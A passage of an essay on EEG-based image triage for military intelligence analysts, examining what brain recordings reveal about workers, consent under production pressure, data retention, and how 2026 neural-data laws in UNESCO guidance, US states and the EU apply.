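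Workload is harder to infer from brain recordings, because the P300 is smaller and later both when a person is busy and when the target is faint. A decoder's score can also stay steady when a person is overloaded, as it did when Ries and colleagues' volunteers performed worse on a second task.

An employer can establish mistakes firmly, but mainly by comparing the analyst's answers with a map of the real targets. More troublingly, a manager might use the EEG to argue that an analyst recognised a target and failed to report it. Suppose an analyst calls a burst empty, but it contains a launcher whose chip has a high score. On the earlier estimate for unreported helipads, a threshold low enough to catch most of them would also flag about one in five chips that evoked no response. Even a real response wouldn't prove that the analyst was aware of the launcher.

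Familiarity with a place is the hardest thing to infer from an analyst's brain signals during an ordinary search. An image chip of the analyst's home town might evoke a response, but so might a bright roof, and the score doesn't distinguish between them. A test designed to detect familiarity could do better by comparing the response with responses to similar pictures of unfamiliar places.

### From helipads to suspects

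Makeig proposed such a test in 2007, in a short list of other intelligence uses for the UCSD system. Interrogators would show a suspect pictures of possible collaborators and use the EEG to estimate whether the suspect knew them. In a second version, which Makeig called a more common kind of "lie detection", they would show objects from a crime scene mixed with unrelated objects of the same kind. The system would repeat pictures that gave uncertain results to increase confidence. Makeig gave no test results for either use.

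Here too, false alarms can outnumber correct detections because targets are rare, and the consequences are worse. If a suspect saw 100 faces, including two associates, a test that was right 90% of the time about both associates and strangers would flag about 12 people, ten of whom the suspect had never met. Showing every face three times and taking the majority result would reduce this to about two associates and three strangers if the errors were independent, but often they wouldn't be. For example, a suspect who recognises a face from the news may respond to it every time, and repetition would make that error look more certain.

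UCSD trained its decoders on willing volunteers who were trying to find a target, but a suspect may look away or concentrate on something else. This matters because the P300 depends heavily on what the viewer is trying to do.

An agency could in principle use the method to investigate its own staff. In a hypothetical leak inquiry, it could insert a journalist's photograph among the satellite images and check whether the analyst's brain signals suggest recognition. This would require little equipment beyond the triage system, and the analyst would have no chance to refuse the test.

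Newer projects assess the person rather than the imagery. The NGA's SENSE project tracks analysts' fatigue to evaluate AI tools. Sternstein (2026) reports in *AI-powered military neurotech* that the US Air Force and the company Neurable have a $1.2 million project to study whether headphones fitted with electrodes can track service members' "cognitive fitness", much as smartwatches have tracked physical fitness in the Space Force. Some scientists told Sternstein that monitoring of mental states may advance faster than protections against misuse of the data.

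Inconvenient hardware has helped protect analysts from being recorded outside their image searches. Nobody wears a gel-filled cap with 256 electrodes for longer than necessary, so a triage recording starts and stops with the search. But analysts could wear headphones that record brain signals through meetings and lunch, so recording could continue after the search ends.

### Can an analyst refuse?

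Freely given consent to brain recording is difficult to obtain from someone whose boss is asking. A soldier may reasonably suspect that refusing a commander's request will affect their next posting, even if the consent form rules this out.

Production targets can create the same pressure without anyone giving an order. By the earlier estimates from Honeywell's test, a scene takes about nine minutes with triage and 22 by hand. In six hours, an analyst with a cap could finish 40 scenes and one without could finish 16. If managers set the target at 30, everyone who refuses the cap will miss it. To make refusal realistic, an agency would have to keep another way of doing the job and judge the people who use it by a separate standard. It would also help if someone outside the chain of command asked analysts for their consent.

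Using decoder scores in performance reviews raises a different problem, because the scores depend partly on anatomy and equipment. A thick skull or a badly fitted cap can lower a careful analyst's score. In Ries and colleagues' test, decoders did work better for people who spotted more targets, but the correlation was 0.71, so the number of targets spotted accounted for only about half of the variation in decoder accuracy (0.71² ≈ 0.5). The test included only 12 people, so the true correlation could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.2 to 0.9.

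A manager who wants to know how well an analyst searches should use the analyst's answers on planted targets. The brain score is a worse measure of the same thing, and the analyst has less control over it.

Makeig proposes training analysts with feedback on their brain responses. This seems harmless if only the analyst sees the feedback, but if a supervisor can also see it, analysts have a reason to produce strong responses rather than search carefully.

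### Strain on the viewer

Makeig acknowledged that RSVP causes discomfort and listed minimising it among the aims of the UCSD design. The pauses between bursts and the gradual changes of scenery probably helped. The cap was also inconvenient because it required scalp preparation and water-based gel. The team was developing dry electrodes in a parallel DARPA project and hoped to use them instead.

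In four of UCSD's pilot sessions, people saw an average of 22,398 chips in 72 minutes. At 12 a second, the chips took only about 31 minutes to show, so people spent more than half of the average session answering, resting or waiting. Makeig doesn't say how much time went to each, but a manager who planned a shift from the display speed alone would badly underestimate how long the work takes.

A full day would be far more demanding than these sessions. The analyst who finishes 40 scenes in six hours would see about 88,000 chips. Sessions of little more than an hour can't show whether an analyst could do that day after day without headaches, eye strain or a drop in accuracy.

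People with photosensitive epilepsy shouldn't view these rapid image streams, because flicker at 5 to 12 flashes a second can trigger seizures. A stream of similar rooftops is milder than a strobe light, but alternating dark and bright image chips could come closer to one, so an agency should screen viewers first and limit jumps in brightness.

### What happens to the raw EEG?

Triage needs only one score for each chip. A system that samples 64 electrodes 256 times a second would record nearly ten million voltages in the ten minutes it takes to triage a scene of 3,300 chips, or about 3,000 for every score. Those voltages also contain other information about the analyst, including alertness.

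Brain recordings may also become more revealing with time, because researchers can use better decoders on old recordings. Cathy Kipp, who sponsored Colorado's neural-data law, raised this concern with KFF Health News, asking of brain data collected today, "what can you read from it five years from now"? An analyst who agrees to be recorded during a search for helipads can't give informed consent to types of analysis that don't exist yet.

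Auditors have a reason to want the EEG recordings kept, because if a launcher turns up in a discarded chip, the recordings may help show whether the analyst or the decoder missed it. A compromise would be to keep the chips, scores and answers for as long as the findings matter, but delete the EEG recordings after a fixed review period. Researchers who wanted to keep the recordings longer would ask the analyst for separate permission.

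Deleting an analyst's recordings may not remove their data from the decoder. Honeywell's decoder, for example, stores some of the analyst's own brain responses from calibration. If an agency has trained a general decoder on recordings from 50 analysts and one withdraws consent, the agency can delete that analyst's files, but it would normally have to retrain the decoder to remove their influence.

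The recordings are also sensitive for the agency. Together with the display log, they show which places drew an analyst's attention, and a foreign intelligence service would like to know that.

### The rules in 2026

| Rule | Does it cover the brain's response to a target? | Does it protect a defence analyst? |
|---|---|---|
| UNESCO recommendation | Yes | It covers work, but binds nobody |
| State consumer privacy laws | Generally, though definitions vary | They regulate businesses, not federal agencies |
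| Vermont's Act 101 | Probably; it has no definition | It has no security exemption, but no duties for employers either |
| California's AB 1883 | Yes | It exempts some work under federal law or contracts |
| EU AI Act's workplace ban | No | The Act excludes defence and national security |

#### UNESCO

UNESCO, the UN agency for education, science and culture, adopted its Recommendation on the Ethics of Neurotechnology in November 2025. A May 2025 draft, which The Sociable quotes, defines neurotechnology to include systems that directly measure or monitor the nervous system. An EEG cap clearly meets that definition, regardless of which brain signals the software is designed to detect.

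The recommendation's principles fit the analyst's situation well. People should be able to choose at any time whether to use neurotechnology, and their consent should be free and informed, according to Inside Privacy's *UNESCO adopts first global framework on neurotechnology ethics*. A brochure from the UK National Commission for UNESCO and its partners explains that use at work should be strictly voluntary, with clear ways to opt in and out. Smedley (2025) reports that the recommendation also warns against using the technology to monitor productivity or profile employees.

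The UK National Commission for UNESCO (2026) also lists military and security uses among the risks of misuse. But UN News (2025) describes the text as non-binding guidance, so a defence agency can disregard it without an exemption.

#### US states

Five states passed neural-data laws between 2024 and 2026, according to Pluribus News' *States race to protect your brain waves as neurotech goes mainstream*: Colorado, California, Connecticut, Montana and Vermont. Delaware's legislature had also passed a bill, but the governor had not yet signed it when the article appeared.

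Most such laws add neural data to the "sensitive" information that existing privacy law protects (Future of Privacy Forum, *The “Neural Data” Goldilocks Problem*). Connecticut's definition covers measurements of the central nervous system (Spivack and Victory, *Neural Data State Tracker Chart*, 2025). Montana's also covers the peripheral nerves, but excludes information inferred from the downstream physical effects of nerve activity (Risk Management Magazine, *State of Mind*, 2026). An EEG response to a helipad fits both definitions, but pupil size, which some decoders now use alongside EEG, might not.

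State neural data laws protect employees unevenly. Collins (2026) told Vermont's legislators in *U.S. State Legislation to Protect Neural Data* that states had mainly amended consumer laws, which protect people who buy and use devices. Colorado requires businesses to get consent first, but excludes employees. California includes them, but gives them only a limited right to opt out, according to Arnold & Porter's *Neural Data Privacy Regulation* (2025).

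Four of the states also require businesses to keep neural data secure. Montana goes further and bans storing it in countries that the US has sanctioned or named as foreign adversaries, according to Law360's *Comparing New Neural Data Privacy Laws In 4 States* (2025). These laws could protect analysts at a private imagery company but not those at NGA, because they regulate businesses and a state generally can't regulate a federal agency's operations.

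The Vermont General Assembly's *An act relating to neurological rights* (2026) recognises rights to neural privacy, to freedom of thought and to change one's mind about neurotechnology. It contains no definitions or penalties, but an advisory council has until January 15, 2027 to recommend some of what is missing.

#### California's workplace law

The most relevant law is California's AB 1883, which Governor Newsom signed on September 30, 2026. GovBuddy's *AB 1883* (2026) gives the full text, which bars employers from using AI surveillance tools to collect neural data from employees or to infer their emotions. The ban depends on where the data come from, so it covers a P300 whether the employer uses it to find helipads or to detect fatigue. The text sets no starting date, so the law should take effect on January 1, 2027, like most California bills signed in 2026.

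The law makes an exception for surveillance tools used "to ensure safety", and an employer might argue that a tired analyst who mistakes a school for a launcher is a safety risk. It also exempts the development of products or services for national security, military, space or defence purposes, but only where an employer reasonably needs the tool to comply with a federal statute, regulation or binding contract. A contractor testing triage under an NGA contract that required EEG would probably qualify, but it probably couldn't use the recordings to rank its staff unless the contract required that too. Routine searching might also fall outside this exemption, since it isn't clearly "development".

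The legislature weakened the bill before passing it. Earlier versions, which CalMatters' *AB 1883* (2026) preserves, would have let employees sue and stopped employers from inferring traits such as religion or disability. The final law leaves enforcement to the state's Labor Commissioner and public prosecutors and sets a penalty of up to $500 per violation.

#### The European Union

The EU's AI Act bans AI systems that infer emotions at work, except for medical or safety reasons. Recognising a helipad isn't an emotion, so detecting that recognition seems to fall outside the ban. So does inferring intentions, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under EU AI Act*, and detecting fatigue, according to CMS's *EU Commission issues guidelines on prohibited AI practices part II*. An employer could therefore run a triage system and an alertness monitor without breaking this particular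 rule.

According to the European Commission's *Commission Guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence practices* (2025), the EU AI Act does not cover AI used for national security, defence or military purposes. A company that used triage to look for storm damage would still have to comply with the Act.

The guidelines seem to allow emotion recognition in staff training if the results are kept from the HR department and don't affect assessment or promotion (Technology's Legal Edge, *EU AI Act spotlight on emotional recognition systems in the workplace*, 2025). This exception isn't in the Act, and the guidelines aren't binding, so employers can't be sure that a court would accept it. But an agency could apply the same limits to brain scores from feedback training.

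### Are existing rules enough?

The first argument for relying on existing rules is that they already require ethics review of research. HRL says an institutional review board, a committee that protects research volunteers, approves all its studies of analysts. A board can require informed consent, limits on data use and the right to withdraw.

Ordinary employment rules may also protect analysts better than special rules for brain data. An employer can learn about errors and fatigue from an analyst's answers and response times, which AB 1883's neural-data ban doesn't cover. Another new California law stops employers from relying only on AI when they discipline or fire someone, according to the Governor of California's *California’s nation-leading AI framework just got stronger* (2026). That law protects an analyst whether the evidence comes from brain recordings or from answers and response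 times.

The opposing case is that review board oversight normally ends when a tool moves from research into routine work. Refusing to use the tool may then end an analyst's career, a risk that volunteers don't face when they leave a study. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *AB 1883* (2026) argues that people shouldn't have to trade privacy for employment. Analysts also have less control over brain data than over a keyboard log, because they decide when to press a key but can't decide what else the EEG will contain.

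The neural-data laws in Colorado, California and Montana also leave a gap. Sean Pauzauskie of the Neurorights Foundation told KFF Health News that they aim to protect the data, not to regulate the algorithms that use them.

Existing rules look adequate for a short trial with volunteers whose managers never see individual results, but inadequate for daily use, especially inside a federal agency. The agency could write its own limits, but it could also change them after a leak or a serious miss, which is when analysts would need them most. Legislation would be more durable, and it needn't obstruct the search of imagery. National security may justify recording an analyst's response to an image of a missile site, but it is a much weaker reason to let a supervisor use that recording in a promotion decision.
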